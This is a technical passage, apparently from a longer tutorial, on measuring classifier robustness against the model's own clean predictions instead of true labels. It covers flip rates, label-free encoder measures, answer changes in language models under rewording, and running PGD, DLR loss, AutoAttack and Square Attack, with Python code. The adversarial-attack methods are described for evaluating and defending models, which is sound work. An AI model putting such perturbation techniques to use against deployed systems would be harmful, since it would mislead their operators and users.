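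Restricting the count to confident inputs requires no labels, but it can exclude most of the changed predictions. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images, and counted how often its answer changed when the question was reworded. Keeping only the most confident 80% of items cut the rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. The discarded 20% must therefore have had a rate of about 38% and contained more than half of all the changes.

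Measuring robustness only on confident inputs makes sense if the deployed system sends all other inputs to a person. The tester should then report the share of inputs kept, and select them by their confidence before the attack, because otherwise the attacker influences which inputs count. An attack can also push a confident input below the confidence threshold without changing the top class. The system would then send that input to a person, so the tester has to decide whether to count this as a changed prediction.

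### Which changes to count

The city with the new traffic cameras could use its vehicle classifier in several ways. Suppose the classifier has four classes, and an attack changes its output on one image like this:

| Class | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Truck | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Ambulance | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Car | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Suppose also that the system turns traffic lights green whenever the probability of an ambulance is at least 0.12. The threshold is low because missing an ambulance is harmful.

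| Event | Did it happen? | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The top class changes | yes, from van to truck | how much the change matters |
| The group changes (emergency or ordinary vehicle) | no | changes within a group |
| The set of the two likeliest classes changes | no | changes of order within the set |
| The ambulance probability crosses 0.12 | yes | movement on one side of the limit |

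A prediction usually counts as changed when the model's top class changes, as in the definition of $S$. This criterion gives a switch from van to truck the same weight as a switch from van to ambulance.

A tester who cares only about some changes of class can sort the classes into groups. If $g$ gives the group of a class, a prediction counts as changed when $g(h(x'))\neq g(h(x))$. The group can't change unless the class does, so the grouped score is never below $S$. With a single group, the score is 100% for every classifier, so the tester should base the groups on how the city uses the predictions, not on the test results. The attack must also search for a change of group, because if it stops at the first change of class, it may stop at "truck" and miss an allowed input that the classifier would label "ambulance".

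Top-$k$ events suit a system that shows a person a list of suggestions. Counting changes in the set of the five most likely classes picks up a swap between fifth and sixth place but misses one between first and second. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, instead used a graded distance that adds up how many places the classes in the top five move, ignoring movement beyond the end of the list. Swapping fifth and sixth place gives a distance of 1, swapping first and second gives 2, and reversing the whole top five gives 12. The average of these distances doesn't show how many inputs changed, because a few large reshuffles can add up to as much as many small ones.

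If the system acts when a probability passes a limit, the natural choice is to count a prediction as changed when it crosses that limit. Upward and downward crossings deserve separate counts, since a missed ambulance and a needless green light have different consequences. The count also depends on how many inputs have probabilities near the limit. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label work tasks by their exposure to automation, then reworded the model's instructions in three ways. The yes-or-no label matched the original for only 84.3% to 88.7% of tasks, but on a graded scale, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level. Most of the disagreements were small moves, which a yes-or-no count can't distinguish from large ones.

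### Fooling rates and flip rates in image benchmarks

The fooling ratio of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is the share of all images whose predictions change, including images the model originally misclassified. Their algorithm builds a single perturbation by going through a set of training images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change a prediction, the algorithm adds the smallest change that would do so, then scales the total back to the permitted size. It stops when the share of changed predictions reaches a target.

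Each perturbation was computed from 10,000 training images. At the same perturbation size, 93.7% of VGG-F's predictions on the validation images changed, as did 77.8% of VGG-19's, the lowest share among the six networks. The perturbation built for VGG-19 also changed more than 53% of predictions on each of the other five networks. A tester who can't see inside a model can therefore use a perturbation built for another model to get a rough upper limit on relative robustness.

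Some of the "fooled" images were already misclassified before they were perturbed. CaffeNet's fooling ratio was 93.3%, so if it misclassified 42.6% of these images, as it did in the DeepFool experiments, the perturbation changed a wrong prediction on at least 35.9% of them. The ratio also needs a baseline. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that a random perturbation had a fooling rate of 8–10%, compared with 34–51% for its own attack on networks trained on ImageNet.

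Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how predictions change when nobody is attacking. From each ImageNet validation image they made short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten ordinary perturbations such as noise, blur, snow, rotation and a slow slide to one side. The flip probability of a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{FP}=\Pr\big[f(x_j)\neq f(x_{j-1})\big]$$

where $x_j$ is a frame picked at random from all the sequences, leaving out each sequence's first frame, and $x_{j-1}$ is the frame just before it. Noise doesn't build up from frame to frame, so for noise they compared every frame with the clean image instead.

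ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences in which the image gradually changes size. Its prediction changed four or five times per 30-step sequence on average.

Comparing predictions between neighboring frames can give a very different result from comparing each frame's prediction with the clean image's. Suppose the prediction changes at the second of 31 frames and then stays the same. It differs in only one of the 30 neighboring pairs, or 3.3%, but all 30 frames after the first differ from the clean image. Relative robustness would count this input as one failure, however many frames differ.

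The benchmark's main score, the flip rate, is a network's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, so that easy and hard perturbations carry similar weight in the average. ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58.0% means that its predictions changed a little over half as often as AlexNet's. The larger ResNeXt-101 had a mean flip rate of 43.2%.

A low flip rate doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defense against adversarial examples, cut the average flip probability of a ResNet-50 by 41% on a smaller version of the benchmark. The defense made ordinary changes to the image less harmful, but other researchers had already shown that an attacker could still find damaging ones.

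### Encoders, which have no predicted class

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use for tasks such as classification. The encoder outputs no class to compare, and almost any perturbation moves the embedding a little, so the tester needs a rule for how far the embedding must move to count as a changed prediction.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, use the distances between unrelated images to judge what counts as a changed prediction. Let $f$ be the encoder, $d$ the distance between two embeddings, and $z$ and $z'$ other images drawn at random. Let $\hat{x}$ be the permitted perturbation of $x$ that moves its embedding farthest, and $x_{\to z}$ the one that brings its embedding closest to that of $z$.

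| Measure | Definition | More robust if |
|---|---|---|
| Universal quantile | $\Pr[d(f(z),f(z'))\leq d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))]$ | lower |
| Breakaway risk | $\Pr[d(f(\hat{x}),f(z))<d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))]$ | lower |
| Nearest-neighbor accuracy | share of images $x$ for which no other image in the dataset is closer to $f(\hat{x})$ than $x$ is | higher |
| Overlap risk | $\Pr[d(f(x),f(z_{\to x}))<d(f(x),f(x_{\to z}))]$ | lower |
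| Adversarial margin | $\dfrac{d(f(x),f(z_{\to x}))-d(f(x),f(x_{\to z}))}{d(f(x),f(z))}$ | higher |

A universal quantile of 50% means that the attack moved the embedding as far as the typical distance between two unrelated images. Breakaway risk is the chance that the perturbed image is closer to a random other image than to its original. Overlap risk involves two attacks, one that makes $x$ resemble $z$ and one that makes $z$ resemble $x$. Overlap occurs if the perturbed $z$ is closer to $x$ than the perturbed $x$ is, in which case the adversarial margin is negative.

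Nearest-neighbor accuracy is the measure most similar to $S$, since it depends on whether the attack changes which original is nearest to each image. It can be zero even when breakaway risk is tiny, because an image fails if even one other image is closer to its perturbed version than its own original is. For the encoder MOCOv2, only 0.254% of other images were closer on average, but in a large dataset every perturbed image had at least one.

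To check these measures, Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to classify embeddings from labeled images. They then attacked the encoder without using the probe, by moving the embedding of a cat photograph toward that of a dog photograph or the reverse. An impersonation succeeds if the probe then predicts the other animal's class. The table compares MOCOv2 with three versions that they trained further on adversarial examples made without labels. Each version was trained with a different attack. One attack pushed images toward other images, another pushed them away from their own embeddings, and the third raised the encoder's training loss.

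| Measure | MOCOv2 | Toward another image | Away from itself | Higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbor accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean accuracy of the probe | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Impersonation success, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation success, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

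The label-free measures improved greatly, but impersonation success roughly halved under a three-step attack and hardly fell under a 50-step one. Part of the reason may be that the overlap test searched weakly. It used ten steps of 0.001, which can move a pixel by only 0.01 from its random starting point, although the budget was 0.05. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also note that the images that fooled the retrained encoders after 50 steps had distortions a person could see.

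An encoder with lower overlap risk can even be more vulnerable to impersonation. The same training on a newer encoder, MOCOv3, cut overlap risk from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%, but impersonation success after 50 steps rose from 90.2% to about 95%. Breakaway risk did reflect the increased vulnerability, since it got worse for all three versions. Among the seven ResNet50-based encoders without adversarial training, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk, at 34.3%, and the highest 50-step impersonation success, at 91.0%. MOCOv2 had an overlap risk of 91.8% and the lowest impersonation success. These success rates count only images that each encoder's probe classified correctly, so the test images differed somewhat between encoders, but that is unlikely to explain such a reversal.

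The evidence is better for ordinary perturbations. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large encoders from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families on nine kinds of image editing, including JPEG compression, blur and fog. Let $P(x,k)$ be image $x$ after an edit of strength $k$, with the unedited image included as one of the options. They scale every embedding to length 1 and compute

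$$R_{\cos}=\frac{1-\min_{k_1,k_2}\cos\big(f(P(x,k_1)),f(P(x,k_2))\big)}{2}$$

$$R_{\text{radius}}=\min_{c}\max_{k}\big\|f(P(x,k))-c\big\|_2$$

Both $R_{\cos}$ and $R_{\text{radius}}$ range from 0 to 1, and lower values mean greater robustness. $R_{\cos}$ depends only on the two embeddings that are farthest apart. $R_{\text{radius}}$ (DivergenceRadius in the paper) is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. If an image has three versions whose embeddings are evenly spaced around a unit circle, $R_{\text{radius}}$ is 1, its maximum, but $R_{\cos}$ is only 0.75.

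To see whether these values predict performance, Liu and colleagues used two classifiers built on the encoders, a linear probe and a zero-shot classifier, which matches an image to the text of each label without further training. On ImageNet, the zero-shot classifier's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 59.0% under glass blur, its worst result. The probe's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.2% under defocus blur. On Food101, a set of food photographs, frost did the most harm to both, cutting the zero-shot classifier's accuracy from 92.0% to 79.3% and the probe's from 94.1% to 85.0%.

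Across the nine edits, the average label-free value correlated with the drop in accuracy at 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the classifier, dataset and measure. So the measures were good at showing which edits would hurt a given classifier most. But each correlation rests on only nine points and doesn't show that the measures can rank different encoders.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the accuracy on perturbed versions of individual images, with small errors. They fitted a straight line that converts the radius into accuracy, using half of the labeled test images, and tested it on the other half. Without labels, one could compute the radius but not fit this line.

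An encoder whose output doesn't depend on its input can also get a good value. When Liu and colleagues trained CLIP only to keep its embeddings stable under JPEG compression, the average radius fell to 0.01 and zero-shot accuracy to 0.16%. When they added a penalty for departing from the original embeddings, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 67.99%.

### Changed answers in language models

A language model can give the same answer in different words, so a tester has to extract the answer before comparing anything. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, does this by searching for keywords. It counts a flip if any rewording $p$ of a question $q$ gets a different answer from the original:

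$$\mathrm{Flip}(M,q)=\mathbb{1}\big[\exists\,p\in P(q):M(p)\neq M(q)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model and $P(q)$ is the list of rewordings. The formula has the same form as the stability risk and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. But the study excludes refusals and replies such as "possibly", which shrinks the denominator. A model that switches from "yes" to "cannot determine" has arguably changed its answer, so it is safer to treat "no answer" as a third outcome.

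If one of four rewordings changes the answer to a question, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts 100% for that question at the question level and 25% at the level of pairs. The question-level rate rises with the number of rewordings, so two such rates are comparable only if they use the same number of rewordings per question. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the rate would be 19% with four rewordings and 64% with twenty.

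Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how often an unimportant rewording can change a model's answer. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis, swapped all the gendered words, and counted how often the model's choice changed. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this flip rate was 14.9%. Rewording one random sentence, which changed a similar share of the text, gave a rate of 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

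The size of the edit acts much like a perturbation budget. In a separate test on 100 patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues reworded between 5% and 60% of the tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. As the share of reworded tokens grew, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% for the question of whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% for whether the patient needed a visit. A flip rate for rewording should therefore be reported with the share of tokens changed, just as an image score is reported with its budget.

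A rewording can easily change the right answer, unlike a small change in pixel values. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* recorded 114 flips for one model, and ten of them came from rewordings that changed the medical meaning or reversed the question. Truth proximity fails in those cases, because the model may have been right to change its answer.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, filtered their rewordings with two automatic checks, and people who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the meaning was exactly the same in 92–98% of them. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) instead tested whether its changes affected accuracy. It generated 30 answers to each original and each altered prompt for 26 models, and found no consistent gain or loss in the number of correct answers. That rules out a general bias, but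 individual alterations could still raise accuracy on one question and lower it on another.

Such offsetting changes are common. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and compared each original answer with the majority answer across rewordings. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had the same accuracy both ways on the benchmark TruthfulQA, but its result changed on 23.1% of questions. For most of their counts, Faghih and colleagues sorted replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which requires reference answers. These counts miss switches from one wrong answer to another, so the number of changed answers may be higher. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counted distinct answers and found that, on average, models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of questions across rewordings.

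Even an unchanged prompt can get different answers, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time. A tester who runs the original once and a rewording once would mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the rewording. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0 reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore runs the same 150 test cases five times at temperature 0, separately from its test of four rewordings, to measure how much the results vary without any rewording.

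Another remedy is to drop the prompts on which the model is undecided. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) runs each prompt ten times and, when it measures the effect of deleting part of a prompt, keeps only prompts that got the same answer in at least 70% of runs. This again limits the denominator to prompts on which the model is confident. Comparing single runs would also still be unreliable, since two runs will differ 42% of the time if the model splits 70 to 30 between two answers.

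What to subtract depends on what is being studied. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, medical question and model, and in 14 of them the edit changed the output more than random sampling did. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no larger than that of a harmless rewording. Someone studying gender bias should therefore subtract the effect of rewording as well as the randomness. Relative robustness measures sensitivity to harmless rewording, so someone studying it should subtract only the randomness.

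One way to measure the randomness is to run the original prompt in several batches of ten, take the most common answer in each, and count how often those answers differ. Each rewording is also run ten times. If the test is whether any of four rewordings changes the answer, the comparison needs four extra batches of the original prompt, because four rewordings have four chances to differ by luck.

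## Running the attack against the clean prediction

To measure relative robustness, a tester records the class a model predicts for each unaltered input, attacks the input using that class in place of the true label, and counts the predictions that change. Most software for standard robustness tests can do this without modification. The result depends heavily on the attack, because a weak one makes the robustness score too high.

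### The procedure

The test fits in a few lines of Python. Here `x` holds images with pixel values from 0 to 1, `eps` is the perturbation budget, and `attack` is any attack that takes a model, images and labels.

```python
model.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    ref = model(x).argmax(dim=1)       # clean predictions

x_adv = attack(model, x, ref)          # ref replaces the true labels

assert (x_adv - x).abs().max() <= eps + 1e-6
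assert x_adv.min() >= 0 and x_adv.max() <= 1

with torch.no_grad():
    changed = model(x_adv).argmax(dim=1) != ref
S = 1 - changed.float().mean()
```

The first line puts the model in evaluation mode. During training, some layers switch off random parts of the network, and others rescale each image using the rest of its batch. A model left in training mode can therefore change its prediction by chance, and the test would count that as a successful attack.

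Once computed, the clean predictions stay fixed. If the attack instead used the model's current prediction at every step, it would start pushing the image away from the new class as soon as the prediction changed, and might push it back to the old one.

The two `assert` lines recheck the budget, since attack code can contain bugs or use a different pixel scale. Printing the largest change also helps. Most attacks move many pixels by the full amount, so a largest change far below `eps` suggests the attack used the wrong scale. If the attacker has to deliver an ordinary image file, the tester should also round the pixels to whole steps of 1/255 before the final count. Rounding can't push a change past a budget of eight whole steps, but it can return the prediction to what it was before the attack.

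The last lines run the model on the finished images. Many attack libraries return the image from the final step, even if an earlier step changed the prediction and a later one changed it back. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a test bench for attacks, which instead keeps the best perturbation found at any step. A tester who runs several attacks should count a prediction as changed if any of them changed it at any step.

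### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks build on PGD. Write $\hat y=h(x)$ for the stored clean prediction and $L$ for a loss that grows as the model moves away from $\hat y$. Each step computes

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),\hat y\big)\Big)$$

where $f$ gives the model's output. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel raises the loss. The sign function discards the size of each entry, so every pixel with a nonzero entry moves by the full step size $\eta$. The projection $P$ then moves any pixel that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value.

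The fragile image from the four-pixel example shows the steps. Its top row is 0.52 and 0.50, and the classifier compares only those two pixels. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, PGD does the following:

| Step | Top left | Top right | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.520 | 0.500 | left |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.508 | left |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.516 | right |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.524 | right |
| 4 | 0.489 | 0.531 | right |

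The prediction changes at step 2. From step 4 on, the projection cancels every update. The bottom pixels don't affect the output, so their gradient is zero and they never change.

This classifier has the same gradient everywhere, but a neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so PGD can get stuck. Testers therefore start it from several random points within the budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used typical settings on small pictures of clothing: 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, from three random starts, keeping the worst result for each image.

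Durgule also recorded how the loss rose during the attack. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed substantially. A smooth curve that levels off is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust. The step at which the prediction first changed distinguished the models better.

### Choosing a loss

The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log q_{\hat y}$, where $q$ is the model's list of class probabilities for the perturbed input. The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, one per class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $q$ with 1 subtracted from the entry for $\hat y$. If the clean probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient at the start is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the attack lowers the first logit and raises the other two.

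Without labels, it may seem more natural to push the output as far as possible from the whole clean output $p$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The loss's gradient with respect to the logits is $q-p$. At the clean input, $q$ equals $p$, so the gradient is exactly (0, 0, 0) and PGD doesn't change the input. In practice, rounding errors may leave tiny nonzero entries, which the sign function turns into full-sized steps in arbitrary directions.

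A random start solves this. If a little noise shifts the probabilities to (0.68, 0.21, 0.11), the gradient becomes (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), and the attack has a direction to follow.

Virtual adversarial training, the method of Miyato and colleagues, uses second derivatives instead. For a small perturbation $r$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 r^{\top}Hr$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives at the clean input $x$. The most harmful small perturbation points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. The attacker can approximate this eigenvector without computing $H$. Starting from a random direction $d$, the attacker takes the divergence's gradient at $x+\xi d$ for a tiny $\xi$, rescales it to length 1, and uses the result as the next $d$. The gradient is roughly $\xi Hd$, so each round turns $d$ further toward the eigenvector.

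Even from a good starting point, maximizing KL divergence can favor an output that keeps the clean prediction over one that changes it. The table compares four outputs for the same input. The margin is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the clean prediction, so it is positive exactly when the prediction has changed.

| Output | Prediction changed? | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Margin |
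|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), clean | no | 0.36 | 0 | −1.25 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | no | 0.02 | 0.59 | −4.58 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | no | 0.92 | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) | yes | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

KL divergence is highest for the second output, in which the model becomes more certain of its original answer. Cross-entropy is highest for the third, in which the original answer loses probability to two others but remains the most likely. Only the margin is highest for the output in which the prediction changes.

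Cross-entropy also fails on very confident models. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction, but in the example it cuts the second class's probability from 0.2 to less than $10^{-54}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the gradient of a published CIFAR-10 model was zero for almost every pixel for this reason. PGD became much more effective once they divided the logits by a constant. In a label-free test, this can happen on any input with a confident clean prediction, including a wrong one.

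The plain margin avoids the vanishing probabilities, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_{\hat y}-\max_{i\neq\hat y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss for the clean output above is −0.64, and multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change it. The loss requires at least three classes.

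Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, traced the failures of cross-entropy to underflow and rounding. They extend an earlier loss, MIFPE, which divides the logits by the gap between the two largest before computing cross-entropy. Their version also adjusts the scale at each step. The table gives the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models after 100 steps of PGD, at a budget of about 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

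| Loss | Neural level sets | TRADES | MMA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% | 55.21% | 47.69% |
| Margin (C&W) | 40.07% | 53.94% | 48.66% |
| DLR | 45.10% | 54.11% | 48.69% |
| MIFPE | 40.15% | 53.27% | 47.24% |
| Adjusted MIFPE | 40.12% | 53.27% | 47.05% |
| AutoAttack, at least 4,900 steps | 39.77% | 53.08% | 39.76% |

On the first model, cross-entropy makes robustness look twice as high as it is. On the TRADES model, the choice of loss changes measured robustness by about two points. On the third model, every 100-step attack gives a robustness figure at least seven points higher than AutoAttack's, so a better loss alone isn't enough.

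A targeted attack is another way to search. It tries to make the model predict one chosen class, rather than any class other than the clean prediction, then repeats this for other classes. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five random restarts of the untargeted attack, both using DLR. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case 35.93% instead of 48.41%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the untargeted attack usually did better.

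With ten classes, nine runs cover every alternative. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes that would be slow, so Croce and Hein targeted the nine highest-scoring classes on the clean image, excluding the correct one. A label-free test excludes the clean prediction instead of the correct class. If that prediction is wrong, the correct class may be among the targets.

### Label leaking

An attack that uses the true label can raise a model's accuracy instead of lowering it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single PGD-like step as large as the whole budget. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images, but 88.7% of images altered by the same attack at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. At least 12% of the images must have been misclassified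 before the attack and correctly classified after it.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the true label, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. They believe the network had learned to recognize these simple, predictable patterns. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied, and with one-step attacks that didn't use the true label. A similar network, trained and tested with steps toward the class to which it assigned the lowest probability, scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones.

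Researchers had not noticed the effect in earlier work on MNIST because it was small there. When Kurakin and colleagues went back to an older MNIST classifier, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

They recommended replacing the true label with the model's most likely class, as relative robustness does. All these images had labels, so the purpose was to make the test fair. They also suggested maximizing the cross-entropy between the model's full output on the clean image and its output on the perturbed image. This cross-entropy differs from KL divergence only by a constant, so its gradient is also zero at the clean image and a one-step attack needs a random start.

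Using the predicted class keeps the true label out of the perturbation, but it doesn't make one-step attacks reliable. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack had no access to true labels. The paper attributes this to one-step adversarial training, which can make the loss curve so sharply that a step along the clean image's gradient lowers the loss. A label-free test should therefore use an attack with many steps.

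### Inputs that a standard test skips

Unlike a standard test, a label-free test also has to attack the images that the model already gets wrong. Suppose a model has 60% clean accuracy on 10,000 images, with 30% stably right and 15% stably wrong, so its relative robustness is 45%. If a tester compares a standard attack's output with the clean predictions, all 4,000 misclassified images will seem stable because the attack skipped them, and the score will be 70%.

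Forcing the standard attack to run on those images doesn't help if it still uses the true label. The fragile wrong image from the four-pixel example has a top row of 0.50 and 0.52. The true answer is "left", but the classifier outputs "right". An attack on the true label darkens the top-left pixel and brightens the top-right one, which increases the classifier's confidence in "right". An attack on the clean prediction does the reverse and changes the output to "left".

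The simplest solution is to give the attack software the stored clean predictions as if they were the true labels. Every image then counts as correctly classified at the start, so the software skips none of them, and the "robust accuracy" it prints is the relative robustness. The clean accuracy it prints should be exactly 100%. If it isn't, the model gave different answers to the same images, and the tester should find out why before trusting the score.

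In this example, the label-free test attacks 10,000 images, two-thirds more than the 6,000 in the standard test. Computing time usually doesn't grow by the same proportion, because an attack can stop as soon as a prediction changes. Stable images take longest because they go through every step of every attack. The label-free test has 4,500 of them and the standard test has 3,000, so the time spent on them grows by half.

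### Checks for a weak attack

If an attack changes few predictions, the model may be robust or the attack's search may be weak. Without a certificate of robustness, a tester can only run stronger attacks and check whether the robustness score falls.

The easiest check is to use more steps and more random starts. If going from 20 steps to 100 lowers the score noticeably, 20 weren't enough. But a score that stops falling doesn't prove the search was good. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops making progress after a few steps, regardless of how many remain.

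Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, starts with steps twice the size of the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if its best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. Out of 43 models, it beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR.

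Another check is to increase the budget. Relative robustness cannot rise as the budget grows, because the attacker can still use every smaller perturbation. A budget of 0.5 also sets an upper limit on the true score, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. An image can then be stable only if its clean prediction matches the model's prediction for that grey. If a model's clean predictions are spread evenly over ten classes, its true score at this budget is at most 10%. If an attack gives a score of 40%, it has failed to find perturbations that change the prediction.

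A gradient-free attack helps when a model's gradients are misleading. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes and keeps those that lower the score of the reference class. It normally finds fewer perturbations than gradient-based attacks, so if it finds more, the gradients may be misleading. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Square Attack lowered the accuracy that remained after gradient-based attacks by more than ten points, to 18.50%. Running it from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the result to 7.40%.

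AutoAttack combines several of these ideas. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, for nine target classes
- a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, robust accuracy came out lower than the original papers reported for all but one. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. Three of the four attacks each failed badly on at least one model. On one model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to zero. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

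### How much attacks and their software differ

Two people who run nominally the same attack can get very different scores. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They gave each attack the same number of passes through the model and recorded robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. An attack's optimality is 100% if, at every budget, it matches the lowest robust accuracy that any of the attacks achieved.

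Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with code from the AdvLib library and 26% with code from the ART library. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed or handled class numbers wrongly. Testing the chosen software on a public model with a known robust accuracy is therefore worthwhile before using it on an unlabeled dataset.

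AutoAttack can be improved on, though not by much for the most common kind of budget, which limits the change to any single pixel, as 8/255 does. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They chose the sets using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, the sets matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 models under the single-pixel limit. They did so on 12 models when the budget limited the perturbation's overall length, and on all 13 when it limited the sum of all the changes.

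The new sets only slightly outperformed AutoAttack under a single-pixel limit, with optimality of 99.1% to 99.9% on the 13 models, compared with AutoAttack's 98.3% to 99.7%. The largest improvement was under the limit on length, where optimality on one ImageNet model rose from 93.7% to 98.4%. These percentages are relative to the best result from Scionis and colleagues' pool of attacks, so an attack outside the pool might do better.

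A smallest-perturbation attack has the further advantage that one run gives the relative robustness score at every budget. With the clean prediction as the reference label, the attack estimates the distance at which each prediction first changes, which Bastani and colleagues defined as pointwise robustness. The tester then counts the distances above a given budget to get the score for that budget.

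The curve matters because models' rankings depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues tested budgets beyond RobustBench's usual ones, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under a limit on length, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under a single-pixel limit.

All of these studies used true labels. Their results carry over to inputs that the model gets right, where the two tests are identical, but they don't show how well the same attacks change predictions that were already wrong.

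### Models with random outputs

Some defenses add randomness to the model, for example by adding noise to each input. This distorts the score in two directions.

First, the prediction may change without any attack. Suppose the model outputs a different class for a certain image in 1% of runs. An attack that checks the prediction after each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of recording at least one change, even if its perturbations have no effect. Such changes make the score too low.

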